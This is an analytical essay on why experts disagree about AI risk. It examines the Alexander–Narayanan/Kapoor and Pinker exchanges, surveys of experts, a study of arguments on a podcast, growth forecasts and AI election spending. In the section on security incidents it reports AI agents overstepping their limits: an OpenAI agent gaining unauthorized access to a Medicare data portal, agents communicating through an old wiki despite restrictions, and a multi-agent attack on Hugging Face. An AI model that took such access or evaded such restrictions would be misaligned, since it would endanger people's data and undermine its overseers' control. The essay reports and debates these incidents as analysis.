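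A question is a crux for someone only if the answer would change their mind. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if the AI research loop gets going and 5 percent if it doesn't, while another says 3 percent and 2 percent. New evidence then convinces both that the chance of the loop is 80 percent rather than 20. The first person's estimate of catastrophe rises from 12 percent to 33, and the second person's rises from 2.2 percent to 2.8. Although they agree on how likely the loop is, their estimates of catastrophe are further apart than before.

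At one point, Alexander did directly challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that outside limits will hold. He wrote that a lab with superintelligence could use it to overcome the other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their idea but did not respond to his objection.

Recursive self-improvement was also somewhat more relevant to their thesis than they suggested. In a footnote, they admit that the thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 the qualification had become much more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He added that no milestone in a lab would suddenly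 put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organization and put the prospects of recursive self-improvement first among the subjects that need evidence. Alexander seems to have been right to press the point.

### What "human ability" means

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error and that people already perform close to the limit. In chess, by contrast, a computer gains a decisive advantage from sheer calculation.

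Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that nothing makes the human level of forecasting special. Evolution on the African savanna did not select for forecasting scores, so it would be odd if our brains had happened to reach the maximum. He also pointed out that forecasting records have been broken before. Philip Tetlock, who began studying the subject in the 1980s, found a small group of superforecasters who beat the previous best, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's estimates. Each record had looked like the limit until someone broke it. He compared treating today's record as the limit to learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light.

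Alexander's argument baffled Narayanan and Kapoor. They use "human ability" to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI. The savanna argument is about the brain alone, and they had never claimed that the brain alone was close to any limit. They asked whether Alexander thought they expected a time traveler from the savanna to predict elections. Alexander had offered the history of better methods as a refutation, but they saw it as support for their own point, that people get better as their tools do. After several readings, they still could not tell where they disagreed with him.

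Each side can be right about what it was discussing. The brain may be far from the best possible forecaster even if a trained team with good software comes close. But Narayanan and Kapoor's definition creates a problem. If human ability includes whatever people can do with AI, it rises with every better model, and AI can hardly ever surpass it. The comparison is meaningful only if the people still contribute, so that a team using the AI beats the AI alone. Their original prediction mostly avoided this problem because it was about teams with "simple automated tools". An experiment can test that version, and neither side has to change its worldview to interpret the result.

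The word "gradual" caused a smaller misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually rather than in one sudden moment. Alexander agreed and said his model had no sudden moments either. He wrote that each point on Mount Everest is barely higher than the point a millimeter away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He meant "without jumps", while they meant something closer to "slowly enough to adjust".

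### The demand for a date

Alexander also complained that he could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular year, so he had to guess. They had compared the present with the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have foreseen electricity. Electrification came about 50 to 100 years after industrialization, and he took that gap as a rough idea of the delay they had in mind.

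Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same conversations from the other side. When people from "AI 2027" asked them what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look much like 2025. The questioners then asked about 2035 and 2045, and treated the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such scenarios is "only a meaningful activity" within the questioners' worldview.

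In "AI 2027", most of what happens to the world follows from what the models can do, so a forecast of capabilities is also a forecast of society. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects depend on laws, companies and habits that people have yet to shape, and that a dated scenario would present these as already settled. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, though successful on the technology, was mostly wrong about the social effects, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

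This is a good reason not to write a month-by-month story, but a weaker reason to refuse any estimate. "Decades" is already a vague estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be wrong if the transformation took three years. A government deciding whether to prepare now would like to know if the world beyond their account is ten years away or a hundred, and Narayanan and Kapoor could give a wide range without describing that world.

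### Pinker and Alexander

Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate on September 20, 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He thought bets were a better idea, but only if they were about verifiable predictions.

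Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed with Pinker's argument that debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had never proposed one for that purpose. He wanted to confront Pinker on a stage about his public writing on AI, which he thought had been "dishonorable". Pinker had treated the challenge as a proposal about method, although Alexander meant it as a complaint about conduct. This is what van Hulst and Yanow mean when they say that people frame the process as well as the issue.

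Pinker addressed part of the complaint. He apologized for any inadvertent offense, praised Alexander warmly and denied calling him names. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that consumes everything, including human bodies, to make paperclips. He said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But Alexander had accused him of making or spreading personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI only because they are male, and anyone could settle that charge by reading the posts.

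Their argument about intelligence also goes wrong. Pinker objects that believers in doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals through humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will pass humans. He says his argument needs nothing more complicated.

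Pinker has therefore refuted the idea that an AI could be omniscient, which Alexander doesn't claim. Alexander argues for steady improvement, which is compatible with Pinker's description of intelligence. An AI could keep improving and become better than people at enough things to be dangerous, even if it had blind spots and had to wait for the results of experiments.

Pinker and Alexander do address the same question when they discuss whether abilities come separately or together. Alexander argues that the AIs that are best at translation also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, known as *g*, and researchers report something like it in rats and primates. If that is right, "good at some problems but not others" is a poor guide to future AI. In 2025, Alexander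 responded more directly to the other limit Pinker proposed, arguing that future systems may learn much more from each observation than current ones do, given that teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two disagreed about whether larger models would stop making simple mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 answered the trophy problem correctly, and a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander takes this as another prediction that AI would not get smarter. That overstates Pinker's claim, because AI could improve a great deal without improving exponentially. But METR's measurements since then do look exponential, so Pinker's doubt looks wrong so far even if he meant only that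 improvement would not be exponential.

Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in November. It opens with the passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. He says Alexander has given no dates for this, but that "AI 2027" named 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. The passage he quotes dates the killing to mid-2030, so 2027 can't be the year of the extinction. A "most likely" year may also have quite a low probability, and Pinker does mention that the median forecasts behind the scenario were later.

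Any story that detailed is very unlikely to come true as written. But Alexander's estimate of a one in four chance of extinction doesn't require this story to come true, because he can add up the chances of every route to extinction. Making one route look silly does little to lower the total. Risk advocates share the blame for this confusion, since they wrote a vivid story partly to make people take the danger seriously, and readers naturally judge the danger by that story.

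Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, presents Alexander and Pinker as disagreeing less than they think. In this account, both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Their agreement may be shallow, because Robbins also describes Alexander as favoring a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. More usefully, Robbins identifies a point where they contradict each other. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. This disagreement is partly about human behavior, and the permissions that companies already give their AI agents are evidence about it.

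### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and better measurements showed which. They say a 10 percent chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet.

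Alexander thinks this distinction is incoherent. Someone who knew the future would put each risk at 0 or 100 percent, and everyone else has to make a judgment. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent.

Alexander also argues that the distinction would be dangerous even if it made sense. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at the rising curve and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes are rare and that this one still required too many assumptions. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the base-raters and accuses them of treating deep uncertainty as a reason to act as if they were certain of safety.

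Alexander reads the passage as a suggestion that policymakers should not focus on such risks, but he concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor "make no explicit recommendations" at this point, and they had proposed resilience partly as a defense against potential catastrophes. He is right, though, that people who reject probability estimates still need some default to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor's default leaves the burden of proof with risk advocates, while Alexander's leaves it with skeptics. Each side can then reject the other's case without examining it closely, because a case that falls short of proof fails if the side making it has the burden.

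Much of the argument over "speculative" risk confuses the question of what to believe with the question of what to do. A person can reasonably think a disaster unlikely and still want to prepare for it. Williams sides with the skeptics on what to believe, since "crazy things rarely happen" and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he says that none of the skeptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so skeptics have to allow that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

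### The same facts, read twice

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that how quickly people are taking up AI is no easier a subject, even though it concerns the present, and that each side seems to become more certain as more evidence comes in.

The two sides cite different evidence on how doctors use AI. Alexander, a doctor himself, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this matches what he sees around him. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores like transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

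Some of this gap is factual, and comparing the questions and samples could show where it comes from. But a better number would not end the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how much people in general use AI and for what, while Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace. In his scenario, the most important adopters are the AI labs, the government and the military, so he learns very little from a cautious hospital.

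Security incidents in 2026 produced a similar split. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a data portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The breach happened on June 18, and OpenAI reported it on September 10 in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's health records.

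In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) sees an everyday security failure. He thinks the labs' belief in an unstoppable "machine god" makes such failures more likely, because people who expect a superintelligence to get past every barrier will put little effort into barriers. He writes of those warning about extinction that "the doomers aren't warning of the risk; they are the risk".

He contrasts this with a remark that an OpenAI researcher known as Roon made in August, before the breach became public. Roon wrote that anyone who expects to "contain these things through human ingenuity" will have a bad time, and that in the long run the only recourse is to make AIs that don't want to do bad things. Someone who thinks this way will see the portal as a small, early example of a system getting past its limits. Most risk advocates seem to have read the summer's earlier incidents the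 same way. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the AI safety community largely saw them as "a crisis for alignment". The incidents included the attack on Hugging Face, involving hundreds of agents, and a case in which agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions.

Korman and Roon can reach their conclusions without disputing the date of the Medicare breach or the unfortunate email. For Korman the important fact is that the controls were poor, and for Roon it would be that an agent tried to get past them at all. They also recommend different work, though a lab could easily do both. Korman claims that worrying about alignment makes companies careless about security, which an investigator could at least check by comparing security at labs that worry more and less about alignment.

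### Is a worldview a bundle?

Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by describing a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values that reinforce each other. For example, someone who assumes that the main limits on AI lie outside the lab will measure its progress by how people use it. They will find that use changes slowly, forecast gradual effects, and see no need for drastic policy. Someone who assumes that capability determines AI's effects will measure capability, find it rising very fast, and forecast an upheaval. Each person's measurements appear to confirm the assumption that led them to choose those measurements.

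They therefore argue that people who look for a middle ground between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" risk ending up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

These views are less tightly linked than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say in the same essay that their economic and safety arguments don't overlap much, so it is coherent to accept one set and reject the other. A person could agree with them that hospitals and factories will take decades to change, and agree with Alexander that nobody will be able to control the most advanced systems without aligning them. That person would expect the economy to change slowly and the systems in the laboratory to be dangerous. Many people would call this a middle position.

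In their November 2026 announcement, Kapoor and colleagues chart views by how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. The group takes both seriously, and criticizes people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The chart allows four combinations of views, which is hard to reconcile with a choice between two indivisible packages of beliefs.

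Williams is a more direct counterexample. He doubts only the speed and scale that risk advocates expect, so he leans towards a slower loop, more uneven and less powerful systems, and a more gradual transformation. These doubts are consistent with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that Williams agrees with them, and he does count Narayanan among the "responsible" skeptics. But at least on policy, he stands between the two camps, because he wants collective decisions to allow for the possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, while they decline to plan beyond the world they describe.

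A weaker version of the claim holds up. People's answers do tend to go together, partly because their assumptions lead them to different evidence. Someone who borrows a conclusion from each side should check that the premises are compatible. But this doesn't prevent the two sides from understanding each other. In at least one organized study, opponents could summarize each other's arguments well.

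How people should argue also depends on how closely the beliefs in a worldview are connected. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, where each side can ask the other what it means, and had held eight to ten in the past year. That format is probably better for clarifying a phrase like "human ability". But if people can accept some parts of a worldview and reject others, a point-by-point reply is more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, and Alexander's argument that a superintelligence could talk its way past red tape still deserves one.

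## Do they disagree about frames, facts or interests?

Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor talked past each other in ways that look like a frame conflict. But people can also argue for years because they have different information, the evidence is too weak to settle the question, or one side makes money from its view.

If the dispute is about facts, it should shrink as both sides see the same evidence. If it is a frame conflict, it should persist even then, because the sides differ on what the evidence means. If it is a conflict of interests, people's views should vary with their employer, funding and perhaps political party. These tests are imperfect, since two people who share a frame can still disagree for decades if they start from very different beliefs and have little evidence to go on.

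The dispute seems mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and people's frames affect how they answer those questions. Interests explain a good deal of the political campaigning, but much less of the disagreement among researchers.

### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the study. Respondents rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale. They also rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

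The answers formed two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

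These clusters are close to the accelerationists' and risk advocates' views of what AI is, which supports a frame account somewhat, but less than it seems to. If an AI has no goals and an off switch always works, the risk of catastrophe probably is overstated, so anyone who thinks consistently will tend to hold these beliefs together. The clusters also overlap. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both.

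In Field's most discussed finding, the least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

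That may be true of some people, but the causation could easily run the other way. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the worry is silly. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also fairly weak, at -0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which a skeptic could use to argue that worry comes from not knowing how these systems work.

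Field's survey included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance.

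If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, reading the arguments should have reduced it. But a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for years of familiarity, and only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text. An experiment that small would detect only a large effect. The result is therefore evidence against the hope that a good essay will convert skeptics, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a long course of reading.

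The written comments tell us more about why people weren't persuaded. One respondent objected that the reading extrapolated from a graph, which anyone with "a scientific brain" knows you can't do. Another objected similarly to extrapolating from orders of magnitude. Both understood the argument but rejected the type of evidence it used. Since capability trends are among the main evidence risk advocates offer, another graph is unlikely to persuade these respondents. Their disagreement looks much more like a difference in frames than a gap in knowledge.

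### Is it about values?

The two sides may also disagree because they want different things, with optimists perhaps caring more about progress and risk advocates more about safety. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where the arguments diverge by analyzing what guests have said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews popular in the technology world.

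They used 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. AI models extracted each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated. Two models did each step separately, and a third combined their answers. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

The models then sorted the premises into five types. Definitions give the meaning of a term, factual premises describe the present, forecasts describe the future, causal premises describe what leads to what, and evaluations concern what is desirable. For example, "AI systems will keep improving" is a forecast, and "a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages" is a causal premise.

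Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with an optimistic conclusion from one speaker and a pessimistic conclusion from another. In 82 percent of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, which are those that would remain even if the speakers resolved another disagreement first. The table compares each premise type's share of the root disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

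| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.1% | 5.5% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements between guests on opposite sides were about what causes what or what will happen. The guests often used current facts but seldom disagreed about them. They also disagreed about values less often than expected.

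Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a bad one's failures. LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that people will have AI assistants that filter out attacks by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk email. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

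Koçak and colleagues summarize the whole debate as design against emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, so its makers can anticipate and control what it does. Pessimists see it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. The debate about jobs was also mainly about forecasts and causes, specifically whether earlier waves of automation are still a good guide to AI's effects. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, though the sample was too small to be sure.

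This is decent evidence that the two sides don't disagree mainly about values. An earlier adversarial collaboration between worried experts and skeptical forecasters also found little moral conflict. Some conflict over values is still possible, because two people who both hate the idea of extinction can disagree about how many delayed cures they would accept to make it 1 percent less likely. An interviewer who asks mostly about science and technology may not uncover this kind of disagreement.

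But the podcast study doesn't count against a frame account. In Schön and Rein's theory, a frame includes beliefs and perceptions as well as values, and "design or emergence" is very similar to "blight or community", since both are questions about what kind of thing we are looking at. The models classed as factual LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks nobody can recover from. Both men can accept that history, but they disagree about whether it is relevant, which is the first sign of a frame conflict.

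Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful, because people can update forecasts as evidence comes in and narrow causal disagreements through research and critical tests. If they are right, much of the dispute is an ordinary policy disagreement about the future. They can't tell from their data whether this is so, because they compared what people had already said and didn't observe how anyone responded to new evidence.

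### Where people start

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides limited evidence of how people respond to opposing arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the experts' was still 25 percent.

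Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) offers a simple explanation for results like this. Its author, a skeptic about explosive growth, took part in Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate on the same question, and finds both sides still using the same arguments. The author thinks this is because the arguments are weak. People are right not to change their minds much in response to weak arguments, so they end up roughly where they started. Their starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI.

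Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different estimates. Suppose one person puts the chance of explosive growth at 5 percent and another at 25, and both see evidence that is one and a half times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the first person should move to about 7 percent and the second to 33. Evidence that was a hundred times as likely would move them to 84 and 97 percent, which could be close enough to end the disagreement.

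The author's main example of a weak argument is a 2026 economic model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. It uses data from decades of automation to simulate what happens as AI takes over more tasks, including inventing new ideas. Under some assumptions, growth passes 20 percent a year and keeps rising, and under others it stays about where it is now. A technologist and an economist can both accept the model without changing their opinions.

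I think this is the most serious rival to the frame account, because it explains how a disagreement can persist through a long exchange of arguments even if everyone shares a frame. The tournament participants all answered the same question in the same units, and if the economy grew by 15 percent, they would presumably admit that it had.

The essay concedes that its argument is partly tautological, since a "weak argument" could be defined as one that fails to change minds. It also doesn't fully explain why the superforecasters halved their estimate after reading the other side's case, though they may have expected better arguments.

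Frames are one likely source of people's starting beliefs. Someone who sees AI as the latest in a line of technologies will start from the growth that electricity and computers brought, which was never close to 15 percent a year. Someone who sees it as a new kind of worker will ask what happens when the number of workers can double every few months. Explaining the disagreement by frames rather than by starting beliefs alone mainly changes the predicted effect of strong evidence. Such evidence should bring people together if only their starting beliefs differ, but people with different frames will also argue about what it shows.

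There are signs that evidence can narrow the disagreement about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4 to 5 percent, while Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent. They still differ hugely from him on growth, but no longer on how good AI will be.

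The remaining disagreement is largely about bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces it to what economists call "weak links". Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work in making something, instantly and for free, and people must do the rest. If everyone moves to that last 10 percent, output can rise tenfold but no further, however good the AI gets. A technologist will answer that AI will soon do the last 10 percent as well. Researchers can check this by watching which tasks people still have to do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise traces the range of forecasts, from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, to three assumptions that already generate testable predictions.

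Gilman (2026) is much gloomier. *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy* argues that society has lost any shared standard for judging claims about the future. In 2016, people thought Donald Trump's promise of 4 percent economic growth was wild. Ten years later, Elon Musk could talk about 100 percent, and 15 percent passed for reasonable in Silicon Valley. For decades, by contrast, Moore's law, the regular increase in the power of computer chips, gave people a shared sense of which computing forecasts were sensible.

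Gilman has a point about the present, but governments publish growth figures every year, so a forecast that the economy will double annually in the 2030s will look clearly right or wrong by 2035. No statistic will settle the question of extinction in time for anyone to act on it, so starting beliefs and frames have more influence there.

The growth dispute also puts risk advocates and the most enthusiastic optimists on the same side. Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that both forecast that AI will be incredibly powerful. When people worried about AI have given him investment advice, it has mostly been to buy shares in companies like Nvidia. Evidence about growth could therefore do a lot to settle the argument between risk advocates and people who see AI as a normal technology. It would do much less to settle the argument between risk advocates and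 accelerationists, who can agree that AI will transform the economy but disagree about whether anyone will survive it.

### Following the money

Interests are easiest to document in American elections, because donors have to file reports. Much of the AI industry's election spending goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

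Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections.

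The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's main AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of which side voters preferred.

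The donations partly follow employers. Investors who would profit from fast growth paid for one network, and a company that sells itself on safety backed the other. But OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same business, and money from the two went to opposing networks. Within OpenAI, too, Sam Altman publicly backed a slower pace in September while the company's president was among the biggest donors to the network that wants light regulation. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

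Anthropic may have an interest in regulation because rules would hold back its competitors, which is roughly what Andreessen and Sacks say about the big labs. But if opposing and supporting regulation both count as signs of greed, a company's position isn't evidence either way. Testing the accusation requires looking at which rules a company asks for and who would bear the cost.

Field's survey gives some idea of how much employers affect researchers' views. On a five-point scale, people in industry rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 3.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But people in industry were less likely than academics to say that safety work wastes time. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but working for a company didn't seem to make people much more dismissive. Safety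 researchers do stand out, and they have a professional stake in the danger being real, but presumably many of them chose the job because they already thought it was.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules. If Sledge's reporting is right, the transfers made the money harder to trace, but that doesn't establish that the network broke the law.

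### The September backlash

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 got enormous attention, and so did the reaction against it. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", attacked METR, or argued that existing liability law could take the place of regulation. All nine lines of attack predated the resignation and spiked right after it.

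Much of what Johnston describes is public. Accounts tied to Leading the Future, to Andreessen Horowitz and to the White House were among the most active. The White House reposted a message from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

Johnston, a critic of the industry, also suspects that industry figures coordinated the campaign, which is harder to establish. A thread with 173 million views would provoke many angry replies even if no one organized them. Johnston also picked out accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample can't show how common industry ties were among all critics. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and thought the warnings were industry hype.

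The critics accused AI safety groups of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston grants that many of these groups are well funded and trying hard to reach the public. Each side can therefore point to the other's funding and treat its arguments as advertising. This lets people avoid answering the arguments, but a claim about AI can be true regardless of who paid to promote it.

### Are the parties taking sides?

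So far, risk advocates' money has not gone to one party and accelerationists' to the other, as one would expect if AI were becoming an ordinary partisan issue. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed the opposite parties from what Trump's posts would suggest. The accelerationist network, Leading the Future, spent about $260,000 to support the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while the risk advocates' network, Public First, spent about $857,000 on his Republican opponent.

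However, donations only show whom donors hope to influence, and a group that wants votes in Congress has good reason to give to both parties. Voters may be dividing differently. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In South Carolina, pro-AI groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, and her opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most of this anger was probably about local effects, electricity bills and jobs rather than superintelligence, but voters who dislike the industry may be more willing to believe that its products are dangerous.

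Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based on forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity. The September posts that called AI safety "woke" are an attempt to make this happen. Once people see caution about AI as the other party's position, becoming more cautious means siding with that party, and a new result from METR won't make that easier.

### How interests and frames feed each other

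Interests and frames are hard to separate partly because people choose their jobs. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool is more likely to invest in an AI startup, and someone who thinks of it as a dangerous agent is more likely to join a safety team. Their money or career then depends on that view, and they have colleagues who share it.

A frame can also make a profitable idea look inevitable. Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026) describes a paper for the Brookings Institution in which three economists make this argument about jobs. They think AI could help workers do more, and ask why so many people expect it to replace workers instead. The reasons they give are that companies like the idea of cutting labor costs and that people in AI have absorbed a vision of the technology from science fiction. Either reason would push companies to build machines that replace people,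 so it would be difficult to say afterwards how much each had contributed.

Cases where someone changes position but not employer are a little more informative. Amodei was running Anthropic both in January 2026, when he was keeping his distance from the "doomers", and in September, when he called for a slower pace. He says the evidence changed. A cynic would say that Anthropic had taken the lead by then and wants the race to slow down while it is ahead. That doesn't explain why Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, since only one company can be in the lead. All four companies might still gain from rules that keep out newcomers, as Andreessen suspects, but that suspicion would be much harder to defend if the rules they asked for applied only to the largest developers.

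## Can deliberation about frames bring the sides closer?

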